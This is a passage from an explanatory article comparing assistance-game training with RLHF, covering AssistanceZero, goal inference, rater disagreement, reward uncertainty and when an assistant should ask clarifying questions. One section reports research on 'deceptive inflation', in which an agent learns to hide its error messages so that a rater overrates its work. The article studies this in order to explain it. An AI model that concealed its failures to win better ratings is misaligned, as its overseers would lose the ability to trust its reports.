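| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant was at a disadvantage because it had only about nine games of expert assistance to imitate, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it. AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps with a simulated person. The comparison shows the advantage of practising with a user model, but it doesn't show how well imitation would work with plenty of expert data.

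In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order and without being told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. Since the participants were new to the assistant and the houses were new to it, the result is good evidence that training with a simulated person can carry over to real people, at least in a task this narrow.

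### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying the same method to conversation, but did not test it. The actions would be messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. Each hidden goal would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. One language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats, would play a person with that task. Another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

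The reward would depend on the whole conversation, so an assistant could benefit from asking questions when the person had described the task incompletely. It would also gain less by fooling the simulated person, since the judge would know the real task. If some tests were hidden from the person as well as the assistant, the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the person had not noticed.

The simulated person is probably the weakest part of this recipe, because simulators tend to be more cooperative than real users, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also points out. The judge is another weak point. Counting correct blocks is simple, but a language model can misjudge whether someone has "dealt with" a folder, and training will reward whatever the judge wrongly marks as success.

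Researchers have since begun training assistants in similar ways. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds parts of a specification from the assistant, trains it with simulated users under different limits on interaction, then tests it with people. The tests measure the quality of the result and the effort the conversation requires.

### Inferring goals from open-ended dialogue

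Another approach leaves the language model's training unchanged and adds an explicit belief about the person's goal. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called GOOD, which writes the possible goals as ordinary sentences. It tells a language model to play a person with a given goal and measures the probability the model assigns to what the real person said. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from these probabilities.

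Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to the person wanting to free space, 0.3 to wanting to tidy up and 0.2 to wanting to hand the project over. The person then says, "Priya will need the final versions next month." If the language model assigns this sentence twice as high a probability for someone tidying up as for someone freeing space, and 20 times as high for someone handing the project over, the new probabilities are 0.10 for freeing space, 0.12 for tidying up and 0.78 for handing over.

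The list of goals can also change. GOOD includes an "unspecified" goal, for which the language model simulates someone with no stated aim. If this goal explains the person's words better than every listed goal, GOOD prompts a language model to propose new ones. The "unspecified" goal serves the same purpose as the "something else" goal in the earlier example, but GOOD can also suggest what the missing goal might be.

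In a test of inference alone, GOOD matched a statement to the right goal 94.4 per cent of the time. The task was fairly easy because the right goal was a rephrasing of the statement and was always on the list. GOOD also helped simulated users shop for groceries and direct a simulated household robot. Human raters preferred its results to those of a version that listed goals without the Bayesian calculation. But they did not significantly prefer its results to those of an assistant that read the whole conversation and kept no list of goals.

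*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to goals that people form as they talk. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must be dairy-free. The hidden goal becomes a changing set of goals, and the reward is the number of them that the assistant satisfies. Solving this game exactly is infeasible, so Ma and colleagues approximate the solution, and they do not claim that their approximation is optimal.

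Instead of calculating the probability of the person's words, one form of the new method asks a language model which of two candidate sets of goals is more likely. Clear wins and losses count for two points each, and ties count for one. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the points for wins and losses, plus 1 each, a candidate's score is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The assistant treats a candidate as settled if its score is at least 0.85 and the uncertainty in the score is low. Three clear wins and no losses give a score of 7/8, or 0.875, which is enough. The assistant can keep asking about candidates that are not yet settled.

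This score measures how often a candidate beats the others on the list, not how likely it is to be right, so a wrong goal can score highly if the alternatives are worse. In the experiments, generating the right goal was harder than recognising it. On 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer among the candidates, the comparison method was always correct, while asking the language model directly was correct 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the method had to generate its own candidates, it was correct 33 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a model that answered the question directly.

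Ma and colleagues also tested complete assistants on shopping, household tasks and two kinds of programming. In each area, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, though GOOD cost somewhat more to run. This comparison favours GOOD because it uses the best of several configurations in each area. Most of the evidence came from simulated users and language-model judges, although human ratings of a subset generally ranked the methods in the same order. The explicit list also lets a person read what the assistant believes and see why it acted.

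### How far these systems are from general assistants

None of these systems is close to a general assistant. AssistanceZero can place and break blocks in one small world, but it cannot ask a question or understand a sentence. It can handle $10^{400}$ goals because the value of a house is the sum of the values of its blocks, so the network can predict each location separately. Few everyday requests split into parts that can be predicted separately. Training also requires a complete plan of every house, and nobody has a comparable record of what people wanted when they asked for help with a folder, a letter or a medical decision.

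GOOD can represent such requests, but it lacks most of what made AssistanceZero effective. It doesn't train the assistant on a reward, and it doesn't search ahead to see what the person's next reply might reveal. A general assistant would have to combine open-ended goals with that kind of planning, and it would need a way to judge success on tasks where counting blocks doesn't work.

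## How does this compare with training on a learned reward model?

A learned reward model lets developers judge success on tasks where they can't just count blocks. In RLHF, developers fit this model to annotators' choices before training the assistant against it, so learning what people want ends before optimisation begins. An assistance policy learns about the goal while it acts, so it can choose actions based on what it is likely to learn later.

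*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two structures. One system used separate modules to infer the reward function and maximise it, while the other did both in a single plan. Rohin Shah, the lead author, told the podcast TalkRL that the paper's aim was to explain why existing assistance models were attractive.

### Planning around an answer that has not arrived

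In the paper's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. Alice might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. A system with two modules cannot form this plan, because one module does the asking and the other does the baking.

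Suppose it is four o'clock, Alice gets home at six, the crust takes two hours and the rest takes one. With the single plan, the right pie is ready at seven. The two-module robot can guess the filling, with a one-in-three chance of serving the right pie at seven, or wait for the answer and serve the right pie at nine.

People often suggested alternating between the modules, perhaps with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. Shah and colleagues included this design to show why it doesn't work. The acting module still plans as if it will learn nothing more. Suppose the right pie is worth 10, a wrong one 0, and a plain cake that Alice quite likes 6. With a one-in-three chance of choosing the right pie, the acting module values a pie at 3.3, so it bakes the cake. A robot that expects Alice to say which pie she wants values the pie at 10 and starts making the crust.

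A single plan also helps the robot decide which questions are worth asking. Shah described a household robot that asks when Alice likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers are part of what Alice wants, so a module that only learns the reward function has a reason to ask for them. A robot that also plans its actions can predict that the answer about aliens will probably never affect what it does.

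The integrated robot can also help with a task it is still learning about. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a complete demonstration in one episode and acts in a later one, so it could help only with the next pie.

Shah and colleagues showed that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance problem in which all communication happens before the robot acts. An optimal assistance policy can do at least as well as reward learning, because it could always choose to communicate first and act afterward. But this comparison assumes optimal agents with a correct model of the person, and Shah acknowledged that computing an optimal assistance policy is intractable.

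The comparison is also about how a system behaves when it runs, while RLHF is a way of training one. Shah told TalkRL that training on human feedback can produce either kind of behaviour. A chatbot can ask a question, wait for the reply and act on it within one conversation if its training rewarded this. So whether RLHF produces the behaviour in the pie example depends on what the ratings measure.

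### Raters with different goals

Ratings often depend on information that is missing from the reward model's input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context. It includes who the rater is, which criterion they are using, and what they think the user wants. If one rater assumes the user needs disk space and another assumes the user wants a tidy folder, the reward model is trained only on the request and their two conflicting choices.

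Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model resolves such conflicts by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers. Under that assumption, the reward model ranks answers by their average number of points.

The table applies this to the request to "deal with the old project folder". It keeps the earlier payoffs but changes the probabilities of the three goals to 0.7, 0.18 and 0.12. Each rater judges by one goal and makes no mistakes, and the raters compare all pairs equally often.

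| Action | Points from raters who want space (0.7) | Tidy up (0.18) | Hand over (0.12) | Average points | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| Archive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 6.58 |
| Sort | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.36 | 3.20 |
| Package | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.54 | 1.20 |

Training on this reward model would produce an assistant that deletes the folder. Archiving comes second for every goal, so it averages two points, and deletion scores higher whenever more than two thirds of raters want the space. But if the other two goals keep the same proportions, deletion has the higher expected value only when that share is above about 90 per cent. When the share is between two thirds and about 90 per cent, the reward model gives the worse action the higher score.

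Like action matching, Borda count needs no common scale for the goals, but it ignores how bad each mistake is. The penalty for a wrong deletion could be 20,000 points instead of 20 without changing the result. Unlike action matching, it gives an action credit for ranking second, which is why archiving almost wins.

More data cannot solve this problem. If the penalty for a wrong deletion were only 1 point, deletion would have an expected value of 6.7 and be the best action, but every rater would make the same choices as before, so the comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of the expected values. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover it, but the ratings would again need a common scale.

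The two orders agree if, for example, hidden context shifts the value of each answer by an independent random amount from the same well-behaved distribution. The folder example is far from this, because the value of deletion varies by 30 points across the goals and the value of archiving by only 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

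Borda count also makes the result depend on which answers the developer compares. Suppose the list includes a second way of packaging the folder that every rater considers equal to the first. Deletion now averages 2.80 points and archiving 2.88, so the assistant archives the folder.

Raters may also have a reason to lie. In the original example, the raters who want a tidy folder could claim to prefer archiving to sorting. That would raise archiving to 2.18 points and prevent the deletion, their worst outcome.

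### Detecting disagreement between raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning, which trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no indication of which was which. In one version, the text explained an estimated 53 per cent of the variation in scores for the mixed labels, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness labels alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels alone. A developer can take a drop like this as a sign that something important is missing from the data.

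They also checked whether each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The cautious models in the table rated each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its score range.

| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
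| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious (normal distribution) | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, cautious (list of possible scores) | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously. When the same distributional models used average scores instead, they rated the harmful answer higher 30.5 and 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than the standard model did. The experiment compared the reward models' scores but did not train a chatbot on them.

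Caution would help in the folder example too, because deletion is the worst option for 30 per cent of raters. But a range of scores describes the raters as a group, so the assistant can't infer from it which goal the current user has.

### Rewarding what looks good

Raters may also misjudge an answer because they see only part of what the assistant did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees observations $o$, forms a belief $B(x \mid o)$ about what actually happened, and rates the result by its expected worth:

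$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_x B(x \mid o)\, G(x)$$

Here $G(x)$ is the true worth of the sequence of events $x$. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good the assistant's work looks to the rater, and trains the assistant to maximise that.

A simplified version of one of their examples, with invented payoffs, shows the effect. An agent can try to install extra software, which works half the time. Success is worth 4. Failure is worth −6 because it breaks something, or −8 if the agent hides the error messages, because that makes the damage harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0. The rater sees only the log, which is empty if the agent did nothing or hid a failure. Let $h$ be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log is empty.

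| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, $h = 0.1$ | Apparent value, $h = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not try | 0 | −0.8 | −7.2 |
| Tries and shows errors | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tries and hides errors | −2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

A trusting rater teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is the worst of the three policies. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent earns a better rating by increasing the rater's overestimate of its work. An empty log looks so bad to a suspicious rater that the agent learns to try openly, even though it should leave the software alone. They call this overjustification, meaning that the agent accepts a worse outcome to correct the rater's low opinion.

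Lang and colleagues proved that if the observations follow deterministically from what happened, and the policy that RLHF favours is not optimal under the true reward, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Scott Emmons, a co-author, explained the difference to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child whose parents have told them to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the sofa is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it, when they are trying to watch television, is overjustification.

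Emmons thought the same trade-off would affect any process that maximises how good the results seem to people. An assistance game avoids it by scoring the agent on the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as an advantage over RLHF, although observation interference remains possible. The advantage requires a training process that can measure the true result, as the Minecraft simulator can. If developers train a language assistant with a simulated user and a judge that reads only the log, the agent can again gain by hiding errors.

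### Correcting for what the rater could not see

Developers can partly repair RLHF by modelling the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with simulated raters. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck because, by their theory, the ratings did not contain enough information.

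The software example shows how information can be missing. With $h = 0.1$, the rating of an empty log is

$$0.9 \times (\text{worth of not trying}) + 0.1 \times (\text{worth of a hidden failure}) = -0.8$$

The true values, 0 and −8, satisfy this equation, but so do −2 and +10. A learner that settled on the second pair would conclude that a hidden failure was desirable. It could rule out that pair only if the rater's beliefs about the two outcomes varied across observations, or if it had other evidence.

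Lang and colleagues proved that when no such ambiguity exists, sufficiently small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. That is more reassuring than the procrastinator example, in which a small change in a person's habits reversed the conclusion about their goal. But the fix requires the developer to have a detailed model of what people believe, and part of RLHF's appeal is that it doesn't need one.

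The agent could also ask the rater whether a hidden failure is worse than no attempt. Emmons told Filan that the answer might resolve the ambiguity, but that basic RLHF has no way to use it. The agent learns to repeat whatever earned the best ratings, so it could ask, ignore the answer and hide the error.

### Rating one reply at a time

Ratings of single replies also discourage useful questions. In the folder example, asking was worth 8 whatever the goal, after subtracting a penalty of 2. A rater who sees only the question sees the penalty but not the benefit. If we add asking to the four actions in the Borda calculation with a payoff of −2, it comes last with 0.3 points out of a possible 4. If raters judge the whole conversation, asking gets 3.0 points and beats deletion, which gets 2.8.

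Developers can therefore remove this fault by changing what they score. For *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), annotators or simulated users judged a question by whether it led to the answer they expected, and ties went to the direct answer. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid c)}\big[R^*(c, f; g)\big]$$

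Here $c$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $f$ is a possible continuation, and $R^*$ measures how well the whole conversation serves the goal $g$. If the assistant cannot see $g$, this is close to the hidden-goal training described earlier. It also depends on simulated users again, because the continuations are only as realistic as the simulator.

### Where a reward model has the advantage

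The reward model can be very accurate when its assumptions hold. Lang and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and colleagues that if a noisily rational rater sees everything and has fixed preferences, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every course of events, up to an added constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The failures described so far come from raters who differ, see too little or judge too early.

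A reward model also needs no list of goals. Raters who think of a handover will vote for packaging even if the designer forgot that goal. The mix of raters serves as the starting belief, which still omits any goal that no rater imagines.

RLHF also needs a much simpler model of people than an assistance game does. It needs only a rule for how raters choose between finished answers. That rule can be wrong too, and Lang and colleagues point out that this can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. But developers can apply the rule to any text that people can compare.

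A reward model that reads the conversation avoids much of the problem of hidden context. In the comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, the reward model saw the whole conversation before the answers it had to score. Suppose the user has mentioned that a colleague, Priya, will need the final versions. In the earlier calculation, this gave probabilities of 0.10 for freeing space, 0.12 for tidying and 0.78 for handing over. If raters assume these goals in the same proportions, packaging gets 2.46 points, archiving 2.00 and deletion 0.30. Packaging also has the highest expected value, at 7.8. The reward model goes wrong mainly when the conversation leaves the goal open and some possible mistakes are much worse than others.

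### Uncertainty about a score

Reward models have another weakness: a standard one gives a single number even for answers unlike anything the raters compared. An assistant can learn to produce answers that the model overrates. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose replacing the single score with a distribution of possible scores $r$ and training the assistant on a pessimistic summary of it:

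$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the degree of pessimism. As $\tau$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the average score, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest possible score. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$. Earlier methods trained several reward models and used the average of their scores, the minimum, or the average minus a variance penalty. This formula includes all three as special cases or approximations.

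Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 5 and the other two score it −5. The average is 3 and the variance is 16.

| Summary of the ten scores | $\tau = 10$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 2.0 | −1.8 | −4.2 |
| Variance penalty | 2.2 | −1.0 | −13.0 |

At $\tau = 0.5$, the variance penalty produces a score far below any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the penalty as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer details of the distribution well. Their paper is theoretical. The method depends on the reward models' disagreement accurately reflecting how wrong they might be, but models trained in similar ways can make the same mistake.

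A reward model's uncertainty can also guide which ratings to collect. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, attached 100 small networks to a reward model and used their disagreement to measure its uncertainty. For each prompt, the assistant wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm collected a comparison of the two answers whose ranking the networks disagreed about most. When one prompt asked whether a passage was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

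This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Part of this gain in data efficiency came from updating the assistant and the reward model continually as ratings arrived, instead of collecting all the ratings first. Asghari and colleagues extrapolated a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons. A larger reward model both simulated the raters and judged the results, so the study did not test how much disagreement among human raters would reduce the gain.

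More ratings reduce uncertainty about a score, which is different from uncertainty about a user's goal. After enough comparisons in the folder example, the ten reward models would all give deletion the top score. The pessimistic formula would then have no disagreement to penalise, and the assistant would still delete the folder without knowing any more about what this particular user wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same distinction. Their method measures variation caused by hidden context, which remains even with unlimited data.

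The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. An assistant that is pessimistic about a score avoids the answer. An assistant with a belief about the user's goals can also avoid an irreversible answer, but it can tell when a question would help too, because the same goal determines the value of every action. From separate score ranges for deleting, sorting and packaging, it could not tell that one reply from the user could settle all three. The method of Asghari and colleagues also asks questions, but it asks raters during training, while an assistance policy can ask the user whose folder would be affected.

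### Training does not determine how the assistant reasons

Shah broadly supports assistance games but doubts that they solve the problem for AI built by scaling up deep learning. Deep learning searches for a program that performs well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. That program would itself have to track what people might want and learn from their behaviour to provide the safety expected from assistance games. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs can behave identically there. Shah would be more enthusiastic if advanced AI were likely to come from explicit planning or search, where a designer could build this reasoning in.

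One program might ask before deleting a folder because it is unsure what the user wants. Another might ask because deletions that followed a "yes" always earned more reward in training. The two behave alike until a user writes, "Yes, but I still need the final versions." The first program stops, while the second deletes everything. Adding such messages to the training data would distinguish these two programs, but other pairs would still be indistinguishable.

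The objection applies equally to RLHF, which also selects a network by its behaviour in training. Even a perfect reward model would not guarantee that the assistant cared about what the model measures. But the objection weakens the case for assistance games more. The off-switch result, for instance, depends on the assistant deferring because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. The case for RLHF never included a comparable explanation of why a trained assistant would accept correction.

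The practical case for assistance training is less vulnerable because it rests on behaviour that researchers can measure. AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions people needed, and that result holds whatever reasoning produced its moves. Mikulik and colleagues provide some evidence about the reasoning itself. They found that agents trained on small tasks with hidden variables performed computations similar to Bayesian ones. AssistanceZero also predicts the house explicitly, but it plays equally well without the search that uses this prediction, so an accurate prediction does not prove that the moves depend on it.

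## When should the assistant ask instead of acting?

A question does nothing to the folder, but the answer can change what the assistant does next. The value of information is the expected gain in later reward from learning something before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the standard definition from decision theory. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, it is

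$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a \sum_g b_y(g)\,Q_g(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(a)$$

where $b_y$ is the assistant's belief after hearing $y$. The first term is the expected reward from hearing the answer and then choosing the best action, and the second is the expected reward from acting now. The assistant should ask if the difference is larger than $c$, the cost to the person of reading the question and replying.

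In the request to "deal with the old project folder", archiving at once is worth 6.3 and knowing the goal is worth 10, so a full answer is worth 3.7 and justifies any cost below that. The archive's expected regret is the same, and the two numbers are always equal, as Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act or Clarify?*

A yes-or-no question is worth less. Suppose the assistant asks "Do you want to free up space?" Half of people say yes, and the assistant earns 10 by deleting the folder. If the answer is no, the probabilities become 0.6 for tidying and 0.4 for handing over, and the best action is sorting, which earns 6 on average. The overall average is 8.0, a gain of 1.7.

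| Question | Best action after "yes" | Best action after "no" | Value before cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to free up space? | Delete, 10 | Sort, 6.0 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Do you want to tidy up? | Sort, 10 | Archive, 6.4 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Do you want to hand it over? | Package, 10 | Archive, 6.6 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Which of the three do you want? | – | – | 10.0 | 3.7 |

Many assistants use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence is below a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores the stakes. In the earlier case where the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the person wants space, deleting has an expected score of 7, and a full answer from the person would raise it by 3. If a wrong deletion scored 0 instead of −20, deleting would have an expected score of 9, and an answer would raise it by only 1. If asking lowers the score by 2, the assistant should ask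 in the first case and act in the second, although it is equally confident in both.

An assistant that judges one question at a time can also act when it should ask. Suppose it can ask only yes-or-no questions, and each one reduces its reward by 2. The best single question gains only 1.7 before that deduction, so the assistant archives the folder and earns 6.3 on average. But if it asked about space and, after a no, asked about tidying, it would always learn the goal. This would take 1.5 questions on average, for an average reward of 10 − 3 = 7.

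### Informative questions and useful questions

A common method is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the goal. If the person always answers correctly, a yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. The most informative question is not always the most useful, because reducing uncertainty helps only if it leads to a better action.

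Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for freeing space, 0.5 for tidying and 0.1 for handing over. Archiving is still the best immediate action, and its expected reward is still 6.3. Asking about tidying provides slightly more information than asking about space (1 bit versus 0.97), but it raises the expected reward by less (2.0 versus 2.7). If the person says they don't want to tidy up, the assistant still can't safely delete anything, because they may want a handover. If they say they don't need the space, the assistant can sort the files with little risk.

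A question can yield a full bit of information and still have no value. If the assistant would provide the guide as both a PDF and a text file anyway, asking which format the person prefers cannot affect what it does.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used both measures in a version of the game Battleship. A captain looks for hidden ships and, on each turn, either fires at a square or asks a partner a yes-or-no question. Their assistant first picks the question with the highest information gain. It then asks that question only if

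$$\gamma \times (\text{chance of a hit after the answer}) > (\text{chance of a hit now})$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for asking a question, with lower values penalizing it more. If the best shot has a 30 per cent chance of hitting and the answer should raise this to 45 per cent, the captain asks at $\gamma = 0.8$ and fires at $\gamma = 0.6$.

The method also allows for mistaken answers. If the partner is wrong one time in ten, even the best question gains only 0.53 bits. Together with better ways of choosing questions and shots, this rule raised the win rate against human players of Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak language model, from 8 to 82 per cent. Information gain works well in Battleship because nearly everything the captain can learn about the board helps with aiming. It is a poorer guide when much of what the assistant could learn is irrelevant to the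 task.

### When people ask

People also consider both uncertainty and stakes when deciding whether to ask. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 125 participants scenarios such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. The participant could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. When the menu was long, participants asked more often if they didn't know the customer's taste. When it was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, because they could list everything.

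Expected regret explains the pattern. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and let $\delta$ be the penalty for reciting the whole menu. Guessing has an expected regret of $\varepsilon$, and listing everything has a regret of $\delta$. The better action therefore has an expected regret of $\min(\varepsilon,\delta)$, which is small if either number is small. In the model of Tsvilodub and colleagues, the probability of asking rises smoothly with this regret.

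In a second experiment, 120 people imagined receiving instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Going from one possible meaning to two raised the rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points out of 100, but going from two to three made no difference. In other scenarios a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but the higher stakes raised the rating by only about 4 points.

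### Estimating the value with a language model

The folder example specifies the goals, probabilities and payoffs, but an assistant in conversation has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues prompt a language model to assign probabilities to the possible goals, predict how a person with each goal would answer a clarifying question, and reassess the probabilities after each imagined answer. They compared this method with confidence thresholds and other baselines in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best-tuned baseline in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. The method has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth compared with a minute of the user's time.

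Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extend the idea to open-ended answers and to users who can correct the assistant. Their system, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed user model. For an ambiguous factual question, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes five guesses about what the user means. It scores each guess from 0 to 10 for consistency with the conversation, and the scores become weights that sum to one.
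2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user with each meaning. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. If the user can correct the assistant, the model also imagines the corrections and a second attempt after each one. It adds the expected worth of that second attempt to the value of acting.
4. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each, it imagines the reply of a user with each meaning, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates it.
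5. REVOIR subtracts the cost of the messages and asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it gives its answer.

The paper uses "value of information" to mean the total value after a reply rather than the gain from it, but both meanings give the same test for whether to ask or act. Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit that the user sets, and beyond that limit the penalty rises with length.

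Step 3 matters because a question takes up everyone's time, while only people who receive the wrong help need to correct it. Suppose the folder assistant can delete the folder but keep a backup for a day. Asking first lowers the reward by 2, to 8. If the assistant deletes first, half of people are satisfied and say nothing. The other half correct the assistant, which lowers the reward by 3, and it then restores the files and does what they wanted. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, so acting first is better. Without the backup, the correction comes too late and deletion is worth −5.

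### What REVOIR achieved

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on planning meals in a simulated household, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. The table shows how many of these preferences the finished meal satisfied and how many questions the assistant asked. The users in these rows did not appear in any training data or examples.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
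|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without example users | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of users whose profiles were among its examples, while the fine-tuned assistant satisfied 44.1 per cent. In both cases, REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

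Asking questions cannot explain all of this improvement, since an assistant that asked 22 questions did worse. Much of it came from how REVOIR represented its belief about preferences, which also affects how accurately it can calculate the value of asking. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version guessed whole sets of preferences at once, and without examples it satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent of them, about the same as an ordinary prompted model.

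The second test used ambiguous factual questions. In one condition the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested. ReAct is a common method in which a model writes a short thought before each action.

| Method | Questions when the answer is final | Questions when users can correct | Corrections | Total with corrections |
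|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, three times that limit | 5.18 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 3.63 |
| Information gain, same higher limit | 8.18 | 7.77 | 1.48 | 9.25 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |
| Confidence threshold | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |

REVOIR was the only method that reduced the combined number of questions and corrections when users could correct it. It did so at all but the lowest of the seven word limits tested.

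REVOIR's answers were not much better than the alternatives. When the answer was final, REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.55 out of 1 with this model, compared with 0.54 for ReAct and 0.49 for answering directly. Running ReAct 20 times at each step and choosing among the results scored 0.56, but used more than three times as much text as REVOIR did at its highest usage. With two stronger models, however, REVOIR beat every version of ReAct.

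All the users in these tests were language models. Nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the user should have accepted the answer, and they agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases. They were more lenient than the simulator, which often rejected answers they would have accepted. The tests may therefore overstate how often real users would correct the assistant, and so how much of a burden corrections would be.

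### How often models ask

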